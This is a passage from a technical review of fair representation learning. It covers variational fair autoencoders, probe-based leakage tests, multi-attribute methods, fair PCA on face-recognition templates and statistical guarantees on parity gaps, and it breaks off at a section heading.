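On Adult, the prototype method predicted income best and had the smallest parity gap. Xie and colleagues report its accuracy as 82.3 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for the VFAE. But the random forest could recover A from the prototype method's representation. Louizos and colleagues attribute such leakage to the method's parity loss, which matches only group averages. They conclude that the VFAE was best at removing A while keeping most of the information about Y.

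They published these results as bar charts without numerical values. In *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, Botros and Tomczak (2018) repeated the Adult and German credit experiments with the same network sizes and a logistic probe. The gap in the table is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities of Y = 1, in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy for Y (%) | Probe accuracy for A (%) | Gap |
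|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, chance level | 75.0 | 67.0 | – |
| Adult, without MMD | 82.0 | 66.1 | 5.4 |
| Adult, with MMD | 81.3 | 67.4 | 2.5 |
| German credit, chance level | 71.1 | 80.1 | – |
| German credit, without MMD | 72.4 | 80.1 | 2.7 |
| German credit, with MMD | 72.7 | 80.1 | 0.6 |

On Adult, the penalty more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by less than a point. This agrees with the original finding that the penalty considerably reduced both discrimination measures. However, the gap is in average scores, not in decisions made with a cut-off.

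The probe results for German credit are almost uninformative. The probe was right for 80.1 percent of people in every case, which is the share of the larger group, so it probably assigned everyone to that group. This can happen even if Z contains a lot of information about A. Suppose Z is a single yes-or-no value that is yes for 30 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one. If the larger group makes up 80 percent of the population, it still outnumbers the smaller one two to one among people with a yes. The most accurate probe therefore always guesses the larger group and scores 80 percent, but a bank that approves everyone with a yes would have a parity gap of 30 points. When groups differ in size, the difference between true and false positive rates, which Olfat and Aswani used, is a better measure of leakage than accuracy.

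The Health data have a similar problem with Y. Only 15 percent of the patients went to hospital in the following year, and every classifier seemed to predict no hospital stay for everyone, which is right 85 percent of the time. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the representations kept anything useful about hospital stays.

Without the MMD penalty, both probes could recover the patients' age group from Z. With it, only the random forest did better than chance, as was also true for the prototype method. This suggests that the penalty removed the linear traces of age but left some nonlinear ones, even though a Gaussian-kernel MMD of exactly zero would rule out both.

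### Retests with stronger probes

Moyer and colleagues trained their own VFAE on Adult and reproduced its low leakage with a logistic regression probe. They then trained a neural network probe with three hidden layers, which identified people's sex with 88.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.5 percent for always guessing the larger group. The accuracy for Y was 84.2 percent.

This is a large leak, because the probe is itself a decision rule based on Z, and its parity gap on the test data is at least 64 points. The gap is smallest if all of the probe's errors fall in the smaller group. In that case, the probe must have classified 64 percent of the smaller group correctly to reach 88.2 percent accuracy overall, so its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 64 points.

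The retest has limitations. Moyer and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which also leaked, with a probe accuracy of 77.6 percent. They used codes of 30 numbers instead of the original 50, and they could not reproduce the leakage that Xie and colleagues reported for either the VFAE or their own method. On German credit, the same kind of probe scored 71.7 percent for the VFAE, slightly below the 72.5 percent it would have scored by always guessing the larger group.

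*Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* (2019) reports a very different result for the VFAE on Adult. The accuracy for A was 67 percent, equal to the share of the larger group, but the accuracy for Y was only 76 percent, about one point better than predicting a low income for everyone. This representation hid A but kept almost no information about Y, while the one in the other retest was useful but leaked A. Different values of β could explain the difference. Neither retest reproduced the result of Louizos and colleagues, in which Z predicts income well and hides A from a nonlinear probe.

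The disagreement also shows that fairness results depend heavily on the choice of probe. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) found in experiments that unfair representations can appear fair when they are tested by predicting A from them.

### Lighting in face photographs

Louizos and colleagues also tested the VFAE on the Extended Yale B dataset, which contains photographs of 38 people lit from different directions. A was the direction of the light, in five groups (front, upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right), and Y was the person's identity. The training set had one photograph of each person per group, 190 in total. This task should be easier than the fairness tasks, because lighting is unrelated to identity, so removing it does not conflict with predicting Y.

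| Representation | Random forest for A (%) | Logistic regression for A (%) | Accuracy for Y (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 95.2 | 96.1 | 78 |
| VFAE | 43.5 | 56.5 | 84.6 |

Removing information about lighting made people easier to recognize, so accuracy for Y rose by almost seven points. Part of the increase may come from tuning, since Louizos and colleagues used no validation set for this experiment.

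"The Variational Fair Autoencoder" describes the probe results as a fall from 96 percent to about 50 percent and concludes that the VFAE effectively removes the lighting information. But chance is 20 percent with five groups of equal size, as in the training set; it would be 50 percent only with two. The logistic probe was 76 points above chance on the original pixels and 36 points above it on the VFAE's codes, so it kept about half of its advantage. The random forest kept about a third. The groups may have been less equal among the test photographs, which would raise the chance level somewhat.

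Logistic regression found more leakage here than the random forest, even though the forest is more flexible. The same happened in all 12 of their experiments on product reviews, where A was the product category. Logistic regression scored 56 to 60 percent and the forest 53 to 56 percent, with a chance level of 50 percent. Since a more flexible probe does not always detect more leakage, an auditor should try several and report the highest score.

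*Unified Adversarial Invariance* gives random chance as the target accuracy for predicting a factor like lighting. On the same dataset, a small neural network used as the probe predicted the lighting from the method's representation with 24 percent accuracy, and the method identified 95 percent of the faces correctly. It used the identity labels but no information about the lighting.

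## Fair autoencoders for several protected attributes

The variational fair autoencoder hides one protected attribute, which the data owner must choose before training. But an insurer may have to consider sex, race and age, and different users of the same data may care about different attributes or combinations of them. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) proposed an autoencoder that lets users decide after training which attributes to remove.

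### Separate and joint parity

Parity for each attribute does not imply parity for their combinations. Olfat and Aswani point out that a method can be fair by sex and by race and still discriminate against women of one racial group. Some invented figures for 1,000 loan applicants show how this happens.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 400 | 230 | 57.5% |
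| White men | 400 | 170 | 42.5% |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Black men | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The bank approves 250 of 500 women, 250 of 500 men, 400 of 800 white applicants and 100 of 200 Black applicants. Every rate is 50 percent, so the parity gaps by sex and by race are both zero. But the bank approves only 20 percent of Black women, compared with 53 percent of everyone else. Small groups are especially exposed to such disparities because a slightly higher approval rate in a larger group can offset them. Here, there are four white women for every Black woman, so approving white women at 7.5 points above the 50 percent average offsets a 30-point shortfall for Black women.

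Olfat and Aswani add an interaction variable to fair PCA to obtain what they call joint fairness. The variable marks the people who belong to both groups, here Black women, and has its own constraints. One such variable is enough for two yes-or-no attributes. If women as a whole and Black women both have the overall approval rate, white women must have it too. The same reasoning applies to Black men, and then to white men.

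The number of combinations of attribute values grows quickly as protected attributes are added. *MIFair* (2026) defines a demographic group as everyone who shares the same values of all protected attributes, and *A Deep Latent Factor Graph Clustering with Fairness-Utility Trade-off Perspective* (2025) builds one category for each combination. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 groups. A training batch of 100 people would average 2.5 people per group, far too few to estimate an MMD penalty for each group.

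### One coordinate per attribute

Creager and colleagues avoid listing the combinations by giving each attribute its own coordinate in the code. The encoder of their flexibly fair VAE outputs a general part g, made up of several numbers, and a single number $b_j$ for each protected attribute $A_j$. A user who wants parity by sex deletes the coordinate for sex. To protect Black women, the user deletes the coordinates for both sex and race. The remaining coordinates form the representation Z. The encoder reads only X, so users don't need to know the protected attributes of new people.

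Training maximizes

$$
\begin{aligned}
& E\big[\log p(x \mid g, b)\big] + \alpha\, E\Big[\sum_j \log p(a_j \mid b_j)\Big] \\
& \quad - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(g, b)\,\Big\Vert\, q(g)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big) - E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(g, b \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(g, b)\big)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The reconstruction term and the final KL term come from the usual lower bound. The term with α ties each coordinate to its attribute by treating $b_j$ as the log-odds that $a_j = 1$, so $b_j = 2$ means a probability of 88 percent.

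The term with γ penalizes dependence between the parts of the code. It is the KL divergence between the actual distribution of codes and one in which g and all the $b_j$ are independent. The numbers within g may still depend on one another, since nobody needs to delete them individually. To estimate this term, Creager and colleagues make fake codes by taking g from one person, $b_1$ from another, and so on. They train a classifier to distinguish real codes from fake ones, and its average log-odds on the real codes approximates the KL divergence. The encoder learns to make the two kinds of code indistinguishable.

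Deletion gives exact parity if each $b_j$ determines its attribute and all parts of the code are mutually independent. The rest of the code is then independent of the pair $(b_1, b_2)$, and therefore of $A_1$ and $A_2$ jointly, so after a user deletes $b_1$ and $b_2$, Z has the same distribution for all four combinations of the attributes. Independence from $b_1$ and $b_2$ separately would not be enough, for the same reason that separate parity was not enough for the bank. If $b_1$ only partly predicts sex, g can contain some of the information about sex that $b_1$ lacks and still be independent of $b_1$.

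The full code is not a fair representation, because it has a labeled column for every protected attribute. A data owner who doesn't trust the users must decide for them which attributes to remove, and delete those columns before releasing the data.

### Correlated attributes

The two conditions contradict each other when the protected attributes are correlated. If $b_1$ reveals $A_1$ and $b_2$ reveals $A_2$, the two coordinates must be as strongly dependent as the attributes.

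Suppose $A_2 = 1$ for 70 percent of the people with $A_1 = 1$ and for 30 percent of the rest, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ encode the two attributes exactly. A user who wants parity for $A_1$ deletes $b_1$ and keeps $b_2$. A bank that then approves everyone with $A_2 = 1$ has a parity gap of 40 points between the groups defined by $A_1$. Deleting $b_2$ as well closes this gap but removes more information. Training has to balance accurate coordinates against independent ones, using the weights α and γ. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that research on disentanglement, the separation of a code into meaningful parts, offers little guidance for correlated attributes.

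### Tests on shapes, neighbourhoods and faces

Creager and colleagues trained each encoder without Y, froze it and deleted the coordinates for the chosen attributes. They then trained a small neural network to predict Y from the remaining coordinates. For a combination of attributes, they measured the parity gap between people with that combination and everyone else. They repeated this for many settings of the weights and mainly reported curves of accuracy against parity gap.

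Their first dataset contained images of white shapes on a black background, sampled so that shape correlated with horizontal position. The protected attributes were shape and size, and Y indicated whether the shape was on the left or right. The comparison included two autoencoders that learn to separate factors without using A. β-VAE puts extra weight on the KL term of the lower bound, and FactorVAE penalizes dependence between coordinates. For these models, the researchers deleted whichever coordinate correlated most with the attribute.

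All the models did well when the protected attribute was size, which had no correlation with position. When the protected attribute was shape, the flexibly fair VAE removed almost all of the parity gap with very little loss of accuracy, while none of the other models reduced the gap by more than about 5 points. The flexibly fair VAE also matched or beat the other models almost everywhere on the combinations of shape and size.

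In a separate test for leakage, the researchers deleted the coordinate for shape and trained a probe to predict shape from the rest of the code. Larger values of α made the probe less accurate, so a stronger link between the coordinate and its attribute helped remove the attribute from the other coordinates. The probe did worse than a classifier that received the true size, rotation and position of the shape. Since position helps predict shape, the code had probably lost some information about position, unless the probe failed to detect it. Training became unstable when γ was large and α was small.

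The second dataset tested the harder case of correlated attributes. It covers 1,994 US neighbourhoods with about 120 statistics each. The protected attributes were the share of Black residents, the average income of Black residents and the share of residents who spoke English poorly. Y was the rate of violent crime. The flexibly fair VAE was generally more accurate than the other models at a given parity gap, but not for every combination of protected attributes. Parity here compares neighbourhoods, so it would not guarantee equal treatment of individual residents.

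The third dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers chose three weakly correlated attributes: being chubby, wearing glasses and being male. They tested each attribute and all 12 combinations of two, such as "male without glasses", with heavy makeup as the target Y. Neither the flexibly fair VAE nor β-VAE was better overall. The flexibly fair VAE was more accurate at every level of the parity gap for men without glasses, but it found no solution with a small gap for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses.

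The classifier-based estimate of the γ term did not work well on the photographs, so Creager and colleagues replaced it with a simpler, biased one. The parity gap was much larger when the final classifier used the encoder's means instead of random draws, so some of the protection came from the noise in those draws, as in the variational fair autoencoder.

These tests give a weaker guarantee than a probe for A would, because a classifier that predicts something other than crime or makeup could have a larger parity gap. Creager and colleagues reported such probes only for the shape images. For the real data, they concluded that no model performed robustly across all the combinations.

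Later methods keep the split between sensitive and non-sensitive parts but change how it works. *FairDRL-ST* (2025) uses a VAE with this split to predict how people move around. Tang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the sensitive part instead of deleting it. *FairSplit* (2026) learns during training which coordinates belong to which part, so the designer does not have to choose the size of each part. It passes only the non-sensitive part to a classifier, but it trains the code and the classifier together on Y, which ties the code to one task.

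### Limiting leakage without an adversary

Another way to handle several attributes is to treat A as the full list of them and reduce the mutual information I(Z; A), which is zero only if the code Z is independent of every combination of attributes. Researchers usually did this with an adversary. In *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018) observed that codes often remain correlated with A even when the encoder and decoder both receive it, so they trained the encoder against a classifier that tries to recover A.

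Moyer and colleagues point out that a weak adversary, like a weak probe, underestimates the leakage, so an encoder that fools it may still reveal A to a better classifier. They derived an upper bound on the leakage instead. If the encoder reads only X, then

$$I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) - I(Z; X \mid A).$$

In words, the leakage is everything that Z reveals about the features, minus what it reveals about them to someone who already knows A. A decoder that receives both Z and A provides an estimate of the second quantity, which leads to

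$$I(Z; A) \le I(Z; X) - H(X \mid A) - E[\log p(x \mid z, a)],$$

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the features once A is known. Suppose this uncertainty is 5 nats, the code contains 4.3 nats about X, and the decoder's average reconstruction loss is 0.9 nats. The code must then contain at least 4.1 nats that A does not supply, which leaves at most 0.2 nats for A.

Training therefore penalizes the total information in the code and rewards accurate reconstruction of the data from the code and A. The total is hard to compute exactly, so Moyer and colleagues use the average KL divergence between the code distributions of every pair of people in a batch, which has a simple formula when those distributions are normal. The method needs no adversary and no separate penalty for each group, but the protected attributes cannot be changed after training. Training can ignore H(X | A) because it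 is constant, but its value is unknown for real data, so a data owner cannot calculate the bound and certify the result.

Moyer and colleagues tested their method with one attribute at a time. In their retest on Adult, their codes leaked less than those of the variational fair autoencoder. The adversarial method of Xie and colleagues leaked the most. Its adversary predicted sex badly during training, but a new probe trained afterwards predicted it with 88.8 percent accuracy. The upper bound used by Moyer and colleagues led to less leakage than the adversary, but the probe's own parity gap on their codes was still at least 31 points, which is far too large for parity.

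### Disentanglement without protected attributes

All the methods above need A during training. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) asked whether an autoencoder could improve fairness without it. If each coordinate captures a single factor of variation, a classifier for Y can rely on the coordinate for Y and ignore the one for A, even if nobody knows which coordinate that is.

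They assumed that Y and A are independent, and proved that even a perfect classifier can then violate parity if the features mix the two. As an invented example, let Y and A be separate fair coin tosses, and let X be 1 if either is 1. The most accurate rule is to predict Y = 1 exactly when X = 1. This gives a yes to everyone with A = 1 but to only half of the people with A = 0.

Locatello and colleagues examined 12,600 autoencoders trained for an earlier study on seven datasets of artificial or staged images whose underlying factors were all known. For each autoencoder, they took every pair of factors, with one as the target Y and the other as the protected attribute A, and trained a classifier for Y on 10,000 labeled examples. They measured unfairness as the average total variation distance between the predictions for each value of A and the predictions overall. Unfairness reached 15 to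 25 percentage points on five of the seven datasets.

Five of the six measures of disentanglement correlated consistently with lower unfairness. More disentangled codes also allowed more accurate predictions, which could explain the correlation, so the researchers compared each autoencoder with the five closest to it in accuracy. The correlation weakened but mostly remained, with exceptions on two datasets. In another test, the most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2 percent of the time.

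These results are hard to apply to lending or hiring because they assume that Y and A are independent. Under that assumption, a perfect classifier of Y automatically satisfies parity, so all the measured unfairness comes from errors. When base rates differ between groups, better predictions can widen the parity gap. Creager and colleagues tested this case in their shape experiment, using images from the same family, and β-VAE and FactorVAE barely reduced the gap. Disentanglement may help when nobody has recorded A, but the evidence does not support using it as a substitute for A when A and Y are correlated.

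### A fair code as a stand-in for ability

A fair VAE can also be one component of a larger method. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (May 2026) used one in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. Their goal is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction, such as a student's expected grade, would have the same distribution if the student had belonged to another group. They assume that a hidden quantity V, such as ability, is independent of A and recoverable from X and A. Under their causal model, counterfactual fairness then means parity among people with the same V, so overall parity is not enough, just as parity by sex was not enough for Black women.

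Their method adjusts an existing model's predictions separately within narrow ranges of V, so it needs an estimate of V. In robustness tests, they took this estimate from a VAE whose code is a single number. An ordinary VAE put information about race into the code. The fair version adds an MMD penalty like the one in the variational fair autoencoder.

The table shows their method's results with each code. All values are relative to an unconstrained model, whose values would all be 1. The gaps are squared Wasserstein distances, which measure how far the groups' predictions would have to shift for their distributions to match.

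| Dataset and code | Prediction error | Gap at equal V | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, ordinary VAE | 1.003 | 0.290 | 0.716 |
| Law school, fair VAE | 1.027 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Neighbourhood crime, ordinary VAE | 1.106 | 0.065 | 0.147 |
| Neighbourhood crime, fair VAE | 1.324 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The fair VAE made the adjustment much more effective, but accuracy fell slightly for law school grades and a lot for crime. The overall gap is better for comparing the two codes, because the gap at equal V depends on how each code defines V. With the fair code for the law school data, a rival method that enforces only overall parity cut the overall gap to 0.004 but left a gap of 0.432 at equal V.

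An explicit statistical model of how ability affects grades and test scores gave gaps of 0.008 and 0.002 on the law school data, so the fair VAE was not essential there. The MMD penalty can make a code independent of race even if the code doesn't measure ability, so the fair VAE's low gaps don't show that it compared equally able students.

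## What other models can still recover after fair PCA: face recognition

A face recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and photographs of the same person get similar lists. A recognition system stores one embedding of each enrolled person as a template and compares new photographs with it. The network is trained only to tell people apart, but anyone who obtains the templates can infer gender and ethnicity from them. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compares fair PCA with more than ten other ways of removing these attributes from finished embeddings. It uses 3.1 million training photographs and several strong probes, so its test is much harder to pass than the earlier ones on census and credit records.

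### Probes and recognition

Each embedding has 512 numbers. The researchers treated gender as binary and divided ethnicity into four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). They fitted the removal methods and trained the probes on photographs of 8,631 people. They tested the gender probes on 3,527 people and the ethnicity probes on 10,877 people, all from other datasets.

The probes were logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour vote, which labels a template according to the most similar training templates. The measure of leakage is the strongest probe's balanced accuracy, which is the share of people it classifies correctly in each group, averaged over the groups. Guessing scores 50 percent for gender and 25 percent for ethnicity. For gender, a balanced accuracy of b corresponds to a parity gap of |2b − 1|.

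The recognition rate is the share of same-person pairs that match when the similarity threshold is set so that one in 1,000 pairs of different people wrongly match. It was 97.6 percent for the original embeddings.

The probes had to be tested on new people because a person's gender and ethnicity labels are the same in every photograph. An attacker who already has a labeled template of someone can find that person's other templates by matching and copy the label. For the same reason, a template that identifies a person exactly also determines that person's gender, so any method that makes templates fully independent of gender has to give up some recognition accuracy.

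### Fair PCA against plain truncation

The table compares the methods at equal numbers of dimensions. All values are percentages, and the recognition rates are for the versions that remove gender.

| Dimensions and method | Recognition | Gender, logistic regression | Gender, neural network | Gender, strongest probe | Ethnicity, strongest probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, no removal | 97.6 | 65.1 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 90.0 |
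| 512, LEACE | 97.6 | 48.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 89.5 |
| 128, plain PCA | 97.0 | 54.5 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 86.5 |
| 128, fair PCA | 97.1 | 48.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| 42, plain PCA | 92.0 | 53.9 | 68.2 | 70.7 | 48.5 |
| 42, PCA followed by LEACE | 91.7 | 47.4 | 67.5 | 70.1 | 46.1 |
| 42, fair PCA | 92.0 | 47.7 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 48.5 |
| 42, fair kernel PCA | 92.2 | 51.4 | 68.1 | 70.3 | – |
| 22, plain PCA | 82.3 | 52.3 | 55.8 | 58.4 | 35.1 |
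| 22, fair PCA | 82.0 | 48.9 | 56.0 | 58.4 | 35.2 |

At 128 dimensions, fair PCA reduces logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, as expected from its constraint on the group means. The neural network still scores 93.4 percent, a parity gap of 87 points, and a vote among the 51 nearest neighbours scores 89.7 percent. Logistic regression was already a weak probe on the original embeddings, where it reached only 65.1 percent and so missed most of the information about gender.

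Fair PCA and plain PCA both leak much less at 42 and 22 dimensions. At 42 dimensions, plain PCA lowers the leakage of gender by 25.3 points and fair PCA by 25.7. The two methods are so close because, of the 470 directions discarded in going from 512 dimensions to 42, fair PCA removes only one for fairness when there are two groups and at most three when there are four. The kernel version did no better for gender, and its public implementation handles only two groups.

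It also matters little which dimensions remain. When Öztürk and colleagues kept a random 42 of the 512 original coordinates, gender leakage was 73.3 percent, less than three points higher than with plain PCA. Without comparing fair PCA to plain PCA at the same number of dimensions, we would mistake protection that comes from compression for an effect of the fairness constraint.

Even that comparison can mislead when a method also harms recognition. Multi-IVE, an earlier method, removes the principal components that best predict the attribute. With 128 components left, its gender leakage was 75.2 percent, against 93.4 percent for plain PCA, but its recognition rate fell to 90.2 percent. Plain PCA with 42 dimensions leaked less and had a higher recognition rate, without using the attribute labels.

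Applying LEACE to the full embedding did not change how well the neural network recovered gender. PFRNet, an autoencoder that matches the groups' first two moments in each coordinate, did little better. Its gender leakage was at least 92.9 percent at every setting with a recognition rate above 50 percent.

### How TEMPER removes more

TEMPER, the researchers' own method, also projects the embedding onto a few dimensions and rescales the result to length one. It starts from the plain PCA projection and adjusts that projection by training against a classifier for A.

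The classifier consists of a neural network and a linear model, and it learns to predict the protected attribute A from the current templates. Its training alternates with that of the projection, which learns to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. For gender, this means a predicted probability of 50 percent for everyone. The classifier also trains on templates from earlier steps, so that the projection cannot return to an earlier way of encoding A that the classifier no longer detects.

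Giving everyone the same template would satisfy this objective perfectly. A second term therefore penalizes changes in the similarity between two photographs of the same person. For original embeddings x and x′ and templates z and z′, the penalty is

$$(z^\top z' - x^\top x')^2,$$

averaged over same-person pairs. It would be large if all templates were identical, because photographs of one person are similar but not the same. Training also includes a variational autoencoder, whose decoder rebuilds the embedding from the template and a separate code for the attribute. After training, the data owner keeps only the projection. Since the penalty requires knowing which photographs show the same person, TEMPER needs identity labels as well as A.

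With 42 dimensions and a light weight on uncertainty, TEMPER had a recognition rate of 92.1 percent and a gender leakage of 54.5 percent. Fair PCA with 42 dimensions had the same recognition rate but a leakage of 70.3 percent, so TEMPER reduced the strongest probe's parity gap from 41 points to 9. When gender leakage was at most 52.5 percent, the best recognition rate was 82.4 percent for TEMPER, 76.7 percent for the best earlier method and 5.1 percent for plain PCA. When ethnicity leakage was at most 27.5 percent, TEMPER reached 79.6 percent and plain PCA 37.3 percent.

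Much of the removal still came from compression. At 22 dimensions, truncation alone accounted for more than 80 percent of TEMPER's reduction in leakage. At 256 dimensions, gender leakage was at least 95.5 percent regardless of how heavily TEMPER weighted uncertainty. The PCA starting point also matters. With 42 dimensions and a heavier weight on uncertainty, leakage rose from 51.7 to 65.8 percent when the researchers replaced PCA with a random projection.

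Hiding gender did not give men and women equal error rates. At a setting with 57 percent leakage, TEMPER brought men's and women's false match rates close together, but the system failed to recognize women in 7.8 percent of same-person comparisons and men in 4.5 percent.

### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe that predicts gender well proves that the template contains gender. A probe that fails proves only that this probe failed. Öztürk and colleagues derive this from the probe's log loss, the average of −log q(A), where q(A) is the probability that the probe gave to the person's true group:

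$$I(Z; A) \ge H(A) - \text{log loss}.$$

H(A) is the uncertainty about A before anyone sees Z, which is 0.69 nats for two groups of equal size. If a probe has a log loss of 0.60 nats, then Z leaks at least 0.09 nats about A. A probe that always predicts 50 percent has a log loss of 0.69 nats, so it shows only that the leakage is at least zero, which is true of every representation.

Several probes in their experiments failed for reasons other than the absence of gender or ethnicity information. In one variant of TEMPER, the classifier used in training fell to 51.8 percent or less, but a new neural network scored at least 62.2 percent on the same models' templates. At one setting of this variant, all templates lay close together, and a neural network that received them unscaled classified everyone as male. A network that first rescaled each coordinate to unit variance, and was trained with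 both genders weighted equally, scored 70.4 percent.

*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* reports the same effect of rescaling for representations trained against an adversary. After this routine step, a classifier no more complex than the original adversary could easily predict A. Some of these representations led to larger parity gaps than a network trained on the raw data with no fairness constraint.

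The largest failure was that of PE-MIU, which cuts each template into blocks and stores them in random order. This hid the information about ethnicity without removing it. With 16 blocks of 32 numbers, the four standard types of probe predicted ethnicity with at most 41.9 percent balanced accuracy. The researchers then wrote an attack that works out the original order from correlations between the numbers. It restored the exact order in 89 percent of test templates, and balanced accuracy rose to 79.7 percent.

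TEMPER's results also weakened when probes trained on half of the people in the test datasets were tested on the other half. Every setting tested for ethnicity then exceeded the 27.5 percent threshold. One setting's result rose from 36.2 to 53.4 percent, which put it behind three earlier methods it had beaten.

### From mutual information to a parity gap

A guarantee has to cover untested models, so it needs an upper bound on the parity gap of any decision based on Z. The total variation distance is such a bound, but it is hard to estimate when Z is continuous. *Controllable Guarantees* uses the mutual information I(Z; A) instead and proves that limiting it also limits the parity gap.

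A simplified version of the proof takes only a few lines. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of Z in the two groups, P its distribution in the whole population, and p the share of people with A = 1. By definition,

$$I(Z; A) = (1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \Vert P) + p\,\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \Vert P).$$

By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least twice the squared total variation distance. Since P is a mixture of the two groups, its distance from P₀ is p times TV(P₀, P₁), and its distance from P₁ is 1 − p times TV(P₀, P₁). Substituting these gives I(Z; A) ≥ 2p(1 − p) TV(P₀, P₁)², and therefore

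$$\text{parity gap} \le \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Z;A)}{2p(1-p)}}.$$

When the groups are the same size, a leakage of 0.005 nats limits the parity gap to 10 points. If one group makes up 5 percent of the population, the limit rises to 23 points, so the guarantee is weaker when one group is small. The published bound is about twice as large when leakage is small. Its proof uses a sharper form of Pinsker's inequality but bounds the parity gap by twice the total variation distance, which is looser than necessary.

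To use the theorem, the data owner needs an upper bound on I(Z; A). Moyer and colleagues' bound contains an unknown constant because it uses a decoder to estimate what Z reveals about X once A is known. *Controllable Guarantees* replaces the decoder with a matching task. A scoring function receives a person's features and M codes from that person's group, and must identify the person's own code. Since all the codes come from the same group, knowing A doesn't help, and success at the task gives a lower bound on what Z reveals about X once A is known. The resulting upper bound on I(Z; A) has no unknown constant, so the data owner can estimate it from data.

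The estimate has weaknesses as a certificate. The matching task can measure at most log M nats, so the bound on leakage is loose when the codes are very detailed. The experiments also doubled the weight of the matching term because this worked better, so training no longer minimized an upper bound. A data owner would have to recompute the bound with the correct weight, on fresh data and with a margin for sampling error.

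The method also trains on Y, although the theorem does not require it. In tests on Adult and a set of health insurance records, it kept more accuracy at a given parity gap than five other methods. On a score for this tradeoff with a maximum of 1, it reached 0.31 on Adult and 0.32 on the health data, compared with 0.25 and 0.20 for the runner-up. These scores come from particular classifiers, so they do not guarantee the same results for other classifiers.

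If face templates identify people reliably, there can be no small upper bound on how much gender information a model can recover from them, because identity determines gender. On TEMPER templates with 42 dimensions and a recognition rate of 81 percent, a neural network predicted gender with 88.7 percent accuracy for people in its training data and 51.7 percent for people outside it. TEMPER therefore protects only people whose templates the attacker has never seen with a gender label.

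### A test with a confidence level

Bounds computed on training data can also fail for new people. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user choose a maximum parity gap ε and a failure probability δ. Their method, FRG, aims to ensure that with probability at least 1 − δ it does not return a representation from which some later model could produce a gap above ε. It works as follows:

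1. Set aside part of the training data for a final test. In the experiments this was 10 percent.
2. Train a representation on the rest. The experiments used a variational autoencoder whose decoder receives A, with a constraint on the estimated parity gap in place of the MMD penalty.
3. Train an adversary on the same data to predict A from Z.
4. Apply the adversary to the data set aside and compute a confidence interval for its parity gap.
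5. Return the representation if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

To compute the confidence interval, FRG randomly pairs people from the two groups and subtracts one prediction from the other, which gives −1, 0 or 1 for each pair. The average difference estimates the parity gap, and Student's t-test gives the margin of error. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and the adversary predicts A = 1 for 54 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other. The measured gap is 4 points, and with δ = 0.1 the interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points, so the representation passes for ε = 0.08 but fails for ε = 0.04.

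FRG doesn't try another candidate after a failure, because repeated attempts would eventually let an unfair representation pass by chance. The guarantee also counts "No Solution Found" as a success. If every candidate were slightly unfair, FRG could reject 90 percent of them and still meet the guarantee, even though every representation it returned would be unfair. A data owner should therefore check how often FRG returns a solution.

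Luo and colleagues ran FRG 20 times per setting on three datasets, with δ = 0.1 and, for Adult, ε between 0.04 and 0.16. FRG returned a representation in at least 90 percent of runs and kept the parity gap within ε at least 90 percent of the time, including when the later model tried to predict A. Several other methods, including the one from *Controllable Guarantees*, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. Twenty runs are few for checking a failure rate of 10 percent, since a method with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 14 percent.

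FRG's guarantee rests on three assumptions, which Luo and colleagues state. The people in the data must be drawn independently from the same population, the sample must be large enough for the t-test, and the adversary must be the best possible one. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. In practice the adversary is a trained classifier, so the confidence interval describes only what that classifier can do. If a better classifier exists, the worst-case gap can be larger than the interval's upper limit. The face experiments show how easily a trained classifier can miss a large leak.

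Luo and colleagues considered replacing the adversary with theoretical upper bounds on the parity gap, but found them too loose to leave useful representations. FARE, an earlier method, avoids the problem by letting Z take only a limited number of values. The total variation distance is then a finite sum, which a data owner can estimate within a margin of error without an adversary. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, FARE also stayed within the limits, but the gaps it certified were often several times larger than ε. Its representations also tended to predict Y less well than FRG's, especially when ε was small.

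## PCA with equal reconstruction error across groups

Compression can also harm a group by describing its members less accurately than everyone else. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, found this in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. They ran ordinary PCA on 42 × 42 pixel images and computed the average reconstruction error separately for men and women. The error was higher for women, by as much as 10 percent of the total error with 20 components. The difference persisted when they sampled men and women equally, so the larger number of men in the collection does not explain it.

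Their remedy, also called "fair PCA", is designed to find a projection that reconstructs every group's data about equally well, not to hide A. We call it equal-reconstruction PCA to avoid confusion. It uses A during training and does not need Y.

### Comparing each group with its own best projection

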